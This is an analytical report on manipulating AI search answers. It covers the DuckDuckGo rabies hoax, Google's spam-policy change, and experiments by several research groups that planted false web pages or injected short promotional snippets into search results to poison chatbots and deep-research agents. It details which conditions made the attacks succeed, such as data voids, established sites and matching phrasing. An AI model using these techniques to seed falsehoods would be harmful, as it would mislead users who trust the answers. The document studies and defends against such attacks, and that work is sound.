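False material on a website clearly caused these answers, but it is less clear that someone published it to deceive AI systems. The leftover message suggests the fictional website was unfinished. It could be meant for investors, or it could be a template that nobody corrected. The website builder advertises that its sites appear "on Google and AI search automatically", so even a careless draft can reach an AI answer. The only documented loss was the reporters' time, but a small investor without their experience might have read the overview and not checked further.

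### The rabies story

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which places short AI answers among the search results, displayed a claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026) adds in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* that it also named Vice President JD Vance as the source of the infection and listed him as dead from it, although both men were alive.

The story grew out of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports that the forum started in January and has 45,000 members. A favourite joke there was that Vance had died of rabies. An article on WKNA49, a site that looked like a local broadcaster's, then extended the story to Trump. It claimed that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had told Trump a bite from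 Vance would give him something like "superpowers".

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that Search Assist cited the WKNA49 article, along with an unrelated ABC News report, so the model was repeating a page it had been given. Tom's Guide called the answer a hallucination that came from Reddit, and apparently mistook WKNA49 for a real news channel. Although the forum's name refers to poisoning AI models, the model probably retrieved the article rather than learning the claim in training, because it cited the article and the delay was short. The article gave the date of death as 7 June, and reports of the answer appeared by 25 June.

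Few people get more news coverage than Trump, but no newspaper had a reason to report that he hadn't died of rabies. The pages that best matched the search behind the answer, "when did trump die of rabies", were therefore the hoax and a story about someone else with rabies. The search also assumed that he was dead. A search for what Trump did that day would have turned up thousands of pages showing that he was alive, but to run it, the system would have had to treat that assumption as possibly false.

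Search Assist also had few sources to compare. DuckDuckGo says its answers always link to one or two sources, and here one was false and the other irrelevant. Dellinger partly excuses DuckDuckGo because it relies on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That seems too generous if DuckDuckGo's search chose the two pages.

DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", which is strong evidence that this happened. The company corrected the answer and planned further updates. There is no documented harm, and anyone who typed that question had most likely already heard the joke. The forum's members had nothing to sell. They wanted to embarrass the AI industry, and the news coverage did so.

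People with political aims could use the same combination of an invented event and a site that looks like a local news outlet. *Dougan-Leak* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports on leaked plans by John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow known for running fake news sites, to get pro-Russian content into AI answers. The leaked files are evidence of what Dougan intended, but they don't establish that any chatbot repeated the material.

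Such campaigns are less effective once reliable outlets cover the subject, as Alyukov and colleagues found with the Pravda network. A test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in August 2026 suggests something similar about chatbots, which mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The AI summaries above search results, the same kind of product that repeated the rabies story, did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026).

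## Google's rule change and its effect on AI answers

On 15 May 2026, three months after the BBC reported the hot dog hoax, Google expanded the definition of spam in its search policies to include attempts to manipulate AI answers. Until then the definition had referred only to attempts to rank highly, although companies were already using sponsored articles and lists in which they ranked themselves to influence AI Overviews.

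### The new wording

The search journalist Barry Schwartz quotes Google's old and new definitions of spam in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old definition was "techniques used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into ranking content highly". The new one covers manipulating the systems into "featuring content prominently". Its two examples are trying to make content rank highly and "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", which include AI Overviews and AI Mode. The policy doesn't apply to ChatGPT or Claude, and it doesn't obviously extend to the separate Gemini app, which also repeated the hot dog claim.

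The penalties stayed the same. Google looks for violations with automated systems and sometimes with human reviewers, who can impose a "manual action" on a site. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. This is a threat to an established company, because the model normally can't use a page that Google has dropped from its results either. But Germain's personal website had hardly any visitors to lose, and a scammer can abandon a penalised site and set up another.

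Below its general definition of spam, Google describes particular kinds, and the hot dog page doesn't fit the ones that seem closest. It had no hidden text, unlike many of the camera pages that Nestaas and colleagues tested. "Scaled content abuse" requires many pages, and Germain needed only one. Google reserves the right to act against any spam it detects, so it could have removed the page under the general definition, but that definition depends on a page's purpose. Germain announced his purpose in a BBC article, whereas a clinic that ranks itself first in a list can say it was writing for patients.

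Two other rules are relevant to the sponsored articles and press releases in Germain's February report. The first, on link spam, bars a company from paying for an article whose links raise its own ranking, unless a label in the page's code marks the links as sponsored. This rule suits a time when advertisers mainly wanted links, but an AI system can pick up a brand's name from an article that doesn't link to it.

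The other rule, the site reputation policy, covers third-party articles placed on a website mainly to benefit from its standing in search. Google's example is a medical site that hosts a low-quality advertising page about the "best casinos". Google generally assumes a new page is as good as the rest of its site, which helps explain why a clinic would pay a news site to run its list. However, the policy exempts press release services, forums and advertorials meant for a publication's own readers.

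Since late August, the penalty under this policy has also depended on the searcher's location. According to *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy* (Montti, 2026), Google has replaced the penalty in the European Economic Area with a system that can rank part of a site separately. For a searcher in France, the casino page would compete with other casino pages without the benefit of the medical site's reputation, while a searcher in the US might not see the page at all.

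### Clarification or crackdown

Google told the BBC that the May edit was a clarification, not a new approach. In his 19 May article, Germain interpreted it as part of a quiet effort to fight the manipulation he had reported.

Google's account of its rules is plausible. AI Overviews draw on search results, so a page that broke the spam rules already risked disappearing from both. But the old definition mentioned only ranking, and an overview can draw on pages that rank too low for the first page of results. The new wording clearly covers pages that rank poorly but shape an AI answer, which the old wording left in doubt.

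Germain based his interpretation more on the AI answers. Ray and another SEO consultant, Harpreet Chatha, had seen the answers changing, but none of the companies would confirm that they had begun to filter out self-promoters. They may have had a good reason, since describing a filter helps people get around it, but their silence means that almost all the evidence comes from outsiders watching the answers.

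Some of the changes were easy to see. When Ray asked about the "real best SEO experts", an AI Overview included a warning that the industry was "saturated with self-proclaimed experts". Ray writes that Claude's answers often included a similar warning. These warnings are useful to readers, but they don't identify which of the experts in the answer wrote their own praise.

### Ray's measurements

In June, Ray tried to find out whether Google was leaving self-promoters out. She chose one question for each of 100 kinds of business software, such as "best survey software". She had Claude retrieve the AI Overviews for 15 April, 15 May and 8 June from Brand Radar, an Ahrefs product that stores AI answers and their sources.

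Eighty of the questions produced an overview. Those overviews cited 323 self-ranking lists, about four per question over the three dates. In 224 cases (69%), the overview didn't recommend the company that published the list.

For "best survey software", the overview cited two lists from a company called Pollfish. It recommended Qualtrics, SurveyMonkey, Google Forms and Typeform, all of which Pollfish had named as competitors, but not Pollfish itself. Ray concludes that Google now chooses its sources separately from its recommendations, so a company's own list can count in favor of its rivals. Makosiewicz also found that self-promotion could lead an AI system to cite a page and then recommend a competitor. He used four months of Brand Radar data, so his result isn't a fully independent check.

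The 69% figure is good evidence that citations and recommendations often don't match, but much weaker evidence that Google had changed anything. Ray's first date was 15 April, so she has no comparable figure from 2025, when the lists supposedly worked well. She also gives a single figure for all three dates, and only the last date came after the day of the policy edit, so the figure can't show what the edit did.

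An omission rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. An overview has room for only a handful of products, so if dozens of companies sell survey software, most will be missing whether or not they publish a list. Language models also learn famous brands in training, and a model that favors those names would leave out Pollfish even without a new filter.

Ray's comparison of the brands fits this explanation about as well as it fits hers. In the categories she checked, the recommended companies generally had far more links from other websites than the omitted ones. Monday, a well-known software company with links from about 75,000 domains, published a list ranking itself and was still recommended. Ray acknowledges that outsiders can't easily establish the cause.

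*Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study that comes closer to the missing comparison. Scrunch, a marketing technology company, examined 10,000 web addresses that AI systems had cited. Answers that cited a brand's own list mentioned the brand 39% of the time and recommended it 7% of the time, compared with 19% and 4% for other answers. So 93% of these brands went without a recommendation, a higher share than Ray's 69%, but they still did better than the comparison group. The lists may not have caused the difference, because a stronger company is probably also better at getting its pages cited. But lists could still help their publishers even with a very high omission rate.

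### The October figures

Ray's later figures are better evidence of a change because they come from another count of 100 business software questions. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that 83% of the AI answers citing a self-ranking list did not recommend its publisher. The spring figure was 69%, but that was a share of cited lists rather than of answers. The number of times overviews cited such lists fell by 38%.

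If that fall also started from the spring counts, the two figures can be combined. For every 100 lists that overviews cited in the spring, 31 came with a recommendation for the publisher. The number for October would be

$$100 \times (1 - 0.38) \times (1 - 0.83) \approx 11$$

That would be a drop of about two-thirds, which is large enough to matter to a company deciding whether to publish a list.

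Google may have caused the drop by filtering out self-promoters, but publishers were also deleting their lists. Shopify once had more than 100 articles that named it the best e-commerce platform, and Ray noticed that it seemed to be removing many of them. Deletions would reduce citations, and they could also raise the omission rate if the companies deleting their lists are well-known ones that tend to get recommended anyway.

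*Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that since about 11 September, Google has been returning false results to some companies that check its rankings automatically. A second company, Nozzle, found them on 8% of pages. Ray's October figures could contain similar errors if they include answers collected after that date. Google's spam policies also prohibit automated queries without its permission, so people may have to break those policies to measure how well Google enforces them.

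Ray benefits commercially from evidence that self-ranking lists are dangerous. She founded the search consultancy Algorythmic, is a vice-president at the marketing agency Amsive, and has spent much of 2026 working with companies that Google had demoted. She was also an important source for Germain, so her measurements don't independently confirm his reporting.

### Other counts of lists

A decline in ChatGPT's citations of lists began before Google's edit. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* covers more than 2 million citations from November 2025 to February 2026, all from a fixed set of questions. The headline result is a 30% fall in citations of lists between December and January:

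| ChatGPT citations | December 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 931,000 | 719,000 | −23% |
| Lists | 160,000 | 111,000 | −30% |
| Lists as a share of all pages | 17.2% | 15.5% | −10% |

Most of the fall happened because ChatGPT linked to fewer pages of every kind. The lists' share fell by only a tenth, and in early February it was back up to 16.7%.

Seer counted any web address containing "best" or "top" as a list, so its figures include independent reviews. Peec AI, which looked at self-promotional lists specifically, found that their share held steady over nearly the same months. Seer also reports that AI Overviews cited lists at a flat or rising rate on the same questions. Since the data end in February, they have no bearing on what the May edit did. (Seer sells advice on AI search too, and its article ends with an invitation to get in touch.)

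Self-ranking lists persisted. Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* put 18,084 software questions to Google Search and five AI products, including ChatGPT and Claude. Between 34% and 47% of the lists cited were self-promotional. Of these, 87% ranked the publisher's own product first, and only 16% clearly disclosed that the publisher sold the product.

*Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study by the marketing analyst Kevin Indig in which the median company-owned list had 38% more search traffic than before Google's January change. The figure matches Ray's by coincidence. Ray, by contrast, had analysed more than 40 sites whose traffic collapsed from about 20 January.

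Both results can be right. Ray examined sites because they had lost traffic, and a median can rise even when a minority of sites fall sharply. Many of the sites in her sample had hundreds or thousands of self-ranking articles and a lot of AI-written text. The January change may therefore have hurt sites that mass-produced content and spared companies with only one or two lists. The change also came four months before the policy edit, so the edit can't have caused it.

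### Spam updates and new guidance

Google enforces its policies partly through spam updates, which improve its automated spam detection. It released four in 2026, in March, June, August and September, compared with one in all of 2025 (Ray, 2026, *Prediction*). The last two began 37 days apart. The September update took nearly 14 days to roll out, while March's took 19.5 hours (Rijo, 2026, *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*).

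At an event in Barcelona, Google said that it was releasing more updates because there is so much more new content, and that it uses AI to catch more spam. Schwartz (2026) reports this in *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*, based on an attendee's recap.

The June update was the first since Google edited its definition of spam to mention AI answers. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, doubts that the new definition will be easy to enforce, citing a Cornell Tech paper on how posts by ordinary users can influence AI systems. Ray published her second count while the September update was rolling out, so the June and August updates may have contributed to her result. But the updates were global and not specific to lists, so it is hard to credit them with a change in how AI Overviews treat one kind of page.

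Google also rewrote some of its advice to site owners on 1 and 2 October. It now says it is "critical" to fact-check AI-generated content by hand before publishing, including titles and image descriptions. Ray reports that its advice on helpful content now lists four qualities human raters use to judge a page: accuracy, originality, effort, and skill or talent. Mass-producing AI text without checking it counts as making hardly any effort, and Google describes invented authors with AI-generated portraits or false credentials as deception.

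Ray's AI-written article about the leftover pizza update would fail the fact-checking advice. Germain's page would do better, because a real journalist wrote it under his own name. Its main failing was accuracy, which is the hardest of the four to judge when no other page covers the subject.

Ray took the October rewrites as a sign that Google was about to release one of its biggest ranking updates, though she acknowledged that nobody outside the company knew. She had a better record than most on such forecasts, having predicted in December 2025 that Google would act against AI-generated content the next year.

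Later in October, Google turned to material that users post on other people's websites. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* that Google's advice on preventing user-generated spam now also covers "tools that let users publish shared pages, generated content, or web apps". In *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, Montti (2026) sees the change as a sign of where manual actions are heading. The advice is for the owners of such sites and tools, who can remove spam without working out who posted it. It is less likely to help with a single believable comment recommending a product, which a moderator has little reason to delete.

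*John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) summarises an interview in which Mueller, who speaks for Google on search, discussed the lists. Mueller thinks lists aren't inherently spam, but that relying on thousands of them is risky. He said people find a trick, others copy it, and "at some point the systems" recognise it. He compared mass-produced AI content to keyword stuffing and white text on a white background, which also worked for a while.

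This history should worry a company that depends on search traffic for years more than someone who needs a false answer for a few days. Germain's page worked within 24 hours, and Daejon Love needed only a screenshot. Mueller was also describing patterns that become easy to recognise because so many people use them, and a single planted page on an obscure subject may never be part of one.

Google's marketing department has since given similar advice. In November, its account told chief marketing officers to stop publishing "top 10" lists, Southern (2026) reports in *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*.

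### Paid videos and mentions

Chatha objects that companies will change tactics. If Google discounts what they write about themselves, they can pay other people to praise them in videos and articles.

Ray's findings give them a reason to do so. She believes that Google's recommendations now depend on how widely a brand is discussed on the web, which would make praise on other websites more valuable. She describes companies that already openly sell mentions and places in "best" lists, usually without any sign of disclosure. If these articles contain links that pass ranking credit, they break Google's link spam rule, but Google first has to find out that somebody paid. Indig's newsletter, Growth Memo, argues that Google can't detect such payments because they happen in private.

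Videos would be an obvious place to spend the money. DesignRush's *SEO Roundup*, citing an Ahrefs study, reports that YouTube is the most cited domain in AI Overviews. YouTube also accounted for more than 18% of citations from outside the top 100 search results. Ahrefs' *38% of AI Overview Citations Pull From The Top 10* reports that most citations came from pages below the top ten, so a video doesn't need to rank near the top to be cited in an answer. Ray found that YouTube, Reddit and Forbes were receiving a growing share of attention in overviews for "best" questions.

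These figures fit Chatha's prediction, but they don't separate paid videos from unpaid ones, so they would look the same if Google had started to prefer honest reviews by independent people. Seer's data on ChatGPT are slight evidence against the prediction for one kind of paid placement, since press releases were among the sources that lost the most citations, while Wikipedia's share rose from 3.6% to 5.9%.

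A direct test would be to count how many of the videos cited in AI overviews for a fixed set of "best" questions carry a paid-promotion label, then repeat the count some months later. An increase would support Chatha, but an unchanged count would be harder to interpret because the sellers with the most to hide are the least likely to use the label.

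## Controlled experiments with planted pages

Ray and the marketing companies studied other people's pages, so they could only guess why an AI system used one list and ignored another. In 2026, several groups of researchers wrote the false pages themselves, which let them change the conditions and count the results. In October, Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi published the experiment closest to Germain's.

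### Fifty-six planted pages

The group drafted 90 false claims and kept 56, after checking that each was harmless and fell into a data void. The claims concerned business, health, law, politics and technology. For each claim, the group published one page of 700 to 1,000 words on the public web. Every page included a few invented names or facts, so that the group could recognise its content in an answer that didn't link to it.

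The claims were of five types, adapted from Golebiewski and boyd's account of how people exploit data voids:

| Type of claim | Example | Answers with planted content |
|---|---|---|
| False detail about a recent event | The small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red | 49% |
| Invented term | The "Mandate Skew Index", the gap between a party's votes and its power | 33% |
| Old term with a new meaning | "Heart balm actions", once lawsuits over emotional harm, now claims for pregnant women | 29% |
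| New name for a familiar idea | "Dual proof login shielding" for two-factor authentication | 27% |
| Conspiracy theory | Governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside | 19% |

These raw rates combine pages on strong and weak websites. After adjusting for website strength and other conditions, the researchers found that false details about events did reliably better than average and conspiracy theories reliably worse. The researchers suggest that search engines favour fresh material about events and that loaded questions may trigger safeguards, but didn't test either explanation.

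The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, and got 504 answers. Planted content or a link to it appeared in 156 of them, or 31%. Of these, 144 cited the page, five used its content without a link, and seven only listed the link.

As a baseline, the group asked ChatGPT about 23 of the claims before publishing the pages. ChatGPT denied 17 and related the other six to real concepts, adding its own unsupported claims in three cases.

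The 504 answers are weaker evidence than the number suggests, since nine of them concern each page. If each page counts as one result, the success rates have a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, and the margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.33}{\sqrt{56}} \approx 0.09$$

The plausible range is therefore about 22% to 40%. Results varied widely between pages. A story about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi appeared in all nine answers, while the 5G story, also on an established website, appeared in none.

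### What counted as success

Guerra and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it included the planted content or a link to it, even if the answer added that nobody could confirm the claim. They didn't show the answers to readers, so the 31% is not an estimate of how many people would have believed the claims.

Their count of warnings comes closer to what a reader would experience. Of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, 40 (26.8%) expressed some doubt about it, for instance by calling the claim unverified. The other 109 gave no warning. For every 100 questions, that means

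$$100 \times \frac{149}{504} \approx 30 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 100 \times \frac{109}{504} \approx 22$$

So about 30 answers in 100 would cite or use the page, and about 22 of those 30 would give no warning.

The questions already contained the planted terms. The group assumed that someone had heard a claim, perhaps in an online forum, and decided to look it up. That would include a parent who asks whether Ulvexa is safe, but not one who asks which supplements are safe for children. The figure of 22 in 100 therefore applies only to people who have already come across the claim. It doesn't show how much rare questions matter in search as a whole, which remains in dispute.

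### The importance of the website

The kind of website made the biggest difference. The group put 20 pages on a site that was more than six years old and already had links from other sites. It put another 21 on new sites that it submitted to Google, and 15 on new sites that it left for search engines to find.

| Website | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
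| New, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The overall 31% thus depends on how many pages the group assigned to each kind of site:

$$\frac{20}{56}(0.56) + \frac{21}{56}(0.29) + \frac{15}{56}(0) \approx 0.31$$

Without the last group, the rate rises to 42.3%. Nobody knows the mix of websites that real manipulators use, so the separate rates are more informative than either average.

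An established site is harder to get than a new one, which limits anyone who wants to plant thousands of pages. This matters less to a company that has run its own website for years, or to a clinic that can pay a news site to publish an article. The experiment did not separate the effects of the established site's age, its links and the way Google indexed it.

Guerra and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the three AI systems, with totals of 33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the others. On the established site, however, Gemini showed planted content twice as often as ChatGPT. Both received the same questions about the same 20 pages, so the choice of topics can't explain the gap. One possible reason is that Gemini searches through Google, whose ranking may have given more weight to the site's history and links.

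The way the group wrote the pages mattered much less. The ten planted pages without statistics, technical terms and references did about as well as the other 46. The sample was large enough to rule out that these features doubled the odds of success, but not that they had a smaller benefit. In a preliminary study of ordinary pages, the group had found that ChatGPT was more likely to retrieve and cite those with these features, which are much the same as the ones that helped in the original GEO experiments.

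This difference makes sense if such features mainly help a page beat its competitors. Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much each of five pages contributed to one answer, while a page in a data void has few or no competitors.

### Sceptical questions

A user might hope to get a better answer by expressing doubt in the question. Adding up the three systems gives the following results for each tone:

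| Tone of question | Planted content appeared | Cited or used with a warning | Cited or used without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 34% | 8% | 24% |
| Neutral | 31% | 5% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 11% | 15% |

Asking in a sceptical tone did little to keep the planted content out of answers, but it did bring more warnings. Together, the two effects cut the share of answers that passed on planted content without a warning from 25% to 15%. The group's conclusion that users can't reliably protect themselves this way therefore seems slightly too pessimistic. Asking sceptically takes little effort, though the benefit is uncertain with so few pages.

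When the question was sceptical, ChatGPT included a warning in 7 of the 13 answers that cited or used a planted page, and Gemini did so in 5 of 17. When the question was neutral, Gemini included one in only 1 of 18.

When the group added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the page's success rate rose from 31% to 39%. Someone who repeats a rumour's exact wording is more likely to find the page behind it, as Kendra Pierre-Louis did when she searched for the hula-hooping traffic police. Asking the systems to look for newer discussions raised the rate only to 34%, and ChatGPT's rate did not change.

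### Keeping the false claims harmless

Planting false pages on the live web risks misleading real people. Guerra and colleagues used invented people and organisations, gave no practical medical advice, and rejected one health claim because it promoted a made-up treatment that could have hurt someone. They also dropped conspiracy theories that resembled ones already in circulation, such as hidden side effects of vaccines. For claims about events, they chose exhibitions and conferences. (The one exception attached a nonsensical story about acrylic nails to the Jeffrey Epstein case, and it appeared in one answer out of nine.)

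The group didn't promote the pages and took them down when the experiment ended. They also switched off the setting that lets OpenAI train models on their ChatGPT conversations.

During the work, the researchers noticed that anyone who opened the browser's developer tools on ChatGPT's website could see the searches behind its answers, along with some internal data. Seeing the searches could help an attacker write a page to match them. The researchers reported the exposure to OpenAI, which at first didn't treat it as a security flaw. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the exposure was unintended and removed the most sensitive data, but left the searches visible on purpose.

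### Crowded subjects

Most of the planted pages had little or no competition. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, using 1,000 real spam websites that had already got into Google's results. Some repeated popular search terms, some belonged to networks of sites that linked to one another, and others showed Google different text from what visitors saw.

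The group ran the matching searches on nine AI systems, three times each. In 15.7% of cases the system didn't search at all. When it did, the spam site was missing from the results 98.2% of the time, and the final answer left out 85.2% of the sites that remained. The share that got through all three stages was

$$(1 - 0.157)(1 - 0.982)(1 - 0.852) \approx 0.002$$

or about two in a thousand.

Much of this protection came from AI systems rewriting the user's question. When Chen and colleagues put the rewritten searches back into Google, 98% no longer found the spam site, because its owner had optimized it for different words. Rewriting gives much less protection in a data void, where different wordings still lead to the same page, as with the hot dog page.

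The figure of two in a thousand also makes the AI systems look more resistant to spam than they were. The group chose websites that had fooled Google, and a different search engine would probably have left many of them out of its results anyway, just as Google leaves out spam that fools its rivals. ChatGPT ran no search for 76% of the queries, usually because it mistook the query for a statement, so it avoided the spam only by accident. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5.

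For a second test, the group built 450 websites for invented brands, labelled them as tests and asked the AI systems to recommend products from them. Some pages had text written to suit the systems. On Perplexity, pages divided into short passages made up 28% of the test pages in the search results, compared with 7% for plain pages. Pages written to match searches a system was likely to run also did well.

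This is good evidence that AI systems favor some kinds of text, but weaker evidence that such text can mislead them in everyday use. The questions restricted the search to the group's own domain, so no real company's page could compete. The OpenAI and Google models refused to open the test pages. Still, a well-written advertisement has few of the features that identify spam. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a page need not contain a false statement or hidden instruction for a fact-checker or filter to detect.

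Accurate pages give a model only limited protection against a false page it reads alongside them. In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) took 247 questions, each with five pages from Google's top results. They had a language model rewrite one page to include a false claim and left the other four unchanged. Three models that anyone can download then answered the questions. An answer scored 1 if it asserted the false claim and 0.5 if it hedged or also gave the truth. The average score was 55.7%.

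Even that doesn't mean that one false page usually outweighs four correct ones, since the other four may not have covered the point in question. Zheng and colleagues also gave the pages directly to their system, so the false page didn't have to appear in live search results first. They started with 1,000 questions and kept about a quarter, those where the rewritten pages passed their quality checks. Together with the spam results, their experiment suggests that when many pages already cover a subject, the hard part is getting a false page into the search results.

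### Posts on popular forums

One way around that difficulty is to add text to a page that already ranks well. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), the Cornell Tech paper behind 404 Media's report on 13-word snippets, studies this method. Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many searches for one question and write a long report with sources. Their searches often lead back to the same few discussions on sites such as Reddit, so running many searches gives less protection against a single bad page than it might seem to. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question about vacuum cleaners.

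The group put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents. To avoid posting anything false online, they intercepted the search results on their way to the agent. Whenever a chosen page came up, they added about 13 words praising a fictional product or business to the short excerpt that the search engine had returned. The probability that a report names the product is then

$$P(\text{named}) = P(\text{page comes up}) \times P(\text{named} \mid \text{page comes up})$$

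| Agent | Page came up | Named the product when it did | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The 38–51% in the paper's abstract comes from the middle column of results. Across all questions, the method worked 22–37% of the time.

These experiments did not depend on a data void. In one example, words added to a Reddit page about food in Austin recommended an invented Mexican restaurant, Sol Azteca. Co-STORM's report described it as "highly recommended" alongside a famous real restaurant. Many web pages cover Mexican food in Austin, but, as with the rabies story, their writers had no reason to contradict the false claim.

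When the page came up, the agents named an invented roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more skeptical of an unknown cryptocurrency.

The simulation made the attack easier by putting the added words straight into the excerpt, whereas a real search engine might choose a different part of the page. A second version dealt with this by adding about 130 words to the end of whole Reddit threads, on up to three pages per topic. The added text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but between 18% and 31% of reports still named the product. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, so a newer model might do better.

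After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements said people were already targeting them this way. The group then tested 460 questions based on posts in such forums. Co-STORM's reports mentioned a nonexistent compound for 46 of them, or 10%. The rate was lower mainly because the questions were more varied, so a chosen page came up only 22% of the time.

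The group didn't attack any commercial agent, because that would have meant posting false text on real websites. It did count the sources that two commercial agents cited. User posts made up 12.1% of citations for Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% (3 of 748) for OpenAI's version. OpenAI's agent may have read other user posts without citing them.

A search engine can't easily remove this kind of manipulation at the source, which is why Southern has doubts about Google's new spam rule. Google can drop a spammer's website with little loss to anyone else, but dropping a Reddit thread because of one comment would also remove all the honest advice in it. Only the forum's moderators can delete just the comment, and they may not recognise it as an advertisement.

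Even determined moderators can miss false material for years. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history for the Chinese Wikipedia that nobody exposed for over a decade. But they didn't test how long text like their own would survive, so the real success rate on a strictly moderated forum could be well below the simulated one.

### Compared with the hot dog page

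The experiments differ from Germain's test, and from one another, in how much competition the false text faced and whether the AI system had to find it:

| Test | Competing pages | How the text reached the system |
|---|---|---|
| Hot dog page | None on the exact subject | Live web search |
| Guerra and colleagues | Few or none | Live web search |
| Chen and colleagues, real spam | Many | Live web search |
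| Chen and colleagues, invented brands | Other test pages only | Search limited to the test domain |
| Zheng and colleagues | Four | Supplied by the researchers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Many | Added to live search results |

The 56 planted pages are the closest match to Germain's hoax, and they make his success look fairly ordinary. Answers contained planted content 56% of the time for the established site and 29% of the time for the new sites submitted to Google. Germain's personal website already existed but had few visitors, so it probably falls somewhere between the two.

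Germain also used a looser standard of success, since he and others asked several times and he reported whether each system had repeated the claim at all. By a similar standard, 33 of the 41 pages on those two kinds of site succeeded, appearing in at least one of their nine answers. Somebody who keeps asking can therefore think the trick works reliably, even when most people who ask once don't see the false claim.

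The timing is harder to compare because Germain got his answers within 24 hours, while the group waited ten days before asking its first questions and so has no success rate for the first day. Google took up to two days to index the pages in the experiment. The results in the paper come from the 25th day, when the answers had become fairly stable. Even then, about one claim in six had a different outcome than in the previous run, which is another reason to give little weight to the conflicting checks that Gizmodo and The Donut made in February.

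None of the planted-page experiments ran the same test on Claude, so nobody has explained why it was the exception in Germain's results. There is also no controlled estimate of how often a planted page gets into AI Overviews, which repeated both of Germain's hoaxes and reach far more people than the Gemini app's answers. Chen and colleagues left AI Overviews out because Google showed them too irregularly, and Guerra and colleagues tested Gemini through its developer interface instead.

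## Proposed defences and their costs

In the experiments, planted pages succeeded most easily when there were no competing pages. The proposed defences act at different points between the search and the reader, and most work worst in that situation.

### Withholding the answer

A company can stop a planted page just before the model writes, by showing no AI answer when the search has found too little. Google said in February that it was working to keep AI Overviews out of these "data voids". Its head of search, Liz Reid, had already blamed them for the errors of 2024, according to MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results*, and the company had announced improvements in March 2025.

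Google doesn't appear to have announced that the work is finished, and outside evidence suggests it isn't. The sandcastle hoax got through in May. In October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* that overviews often appear even when Google can't match a query to any web page. When he searched for what looked like random typing, he got an overview saying that it might be a typo and offering to help. He thinks Google wants to answer every query, however unusual.

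That reply contained no false information, and it shows that the system can recognise nonsense. A data void with one planted page is harder to recognise, because the search finds a page that fits the question very well. Schwartz's examples don't cover that case and he gives no counts, so the sandcastle hoax is still the more direct evidence, although it is only one success and dates from May.

Withholding an AI answer has fewer drawbacks in Google Search than elsewhere. Without an overview, someone asking about hot dogs would still have found Germain's page among the ordinary results, under its own title and web address. ChatGPT has no list of results to show instead, so it would have to tell the user it had found too little information. A company that does this often may lose users to a competitor that always answers.

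### Disclosing weak support

Ray proposed the milder remedy of letting the model answer but telling the reader when the facts come from a press release or a single page. This would apply when the model writes its answer, and it would have helped with a Google AI Overview that the SEO consultant Joy Hawkins found. The overview listed several law firms, and its main source for all of them was one lawyer's self-promoting list. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Local Results Pulling From Low-Quality Listicles* reproduced the result after several attempts. The overview linked to that list instead of the firms' own websites, so a reader could easily have mistaken it for a survey of the market.

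AI systems already give some warnings, but in the Abu Dhabi experiment only about a quarter of the answers that cited or used planted pages had one. A system could warn users more consistently by counting the pages that support a claim, but one person can write several pages. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who publishes a false claim on one website and cites it from another. The link works and the cited page supports the claim, but the operator created that page to do so.

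Pages can also agree without anyone coordinating them. In Search Engine Journal, Ray describes AI-generated articles that claimed to list the "winners and losers" of Google's March 2026 core update while it was still rolling out. The articles named no website that had won or lost. A system that counts agreeing pages would have found several sources for a claim with no evidence.

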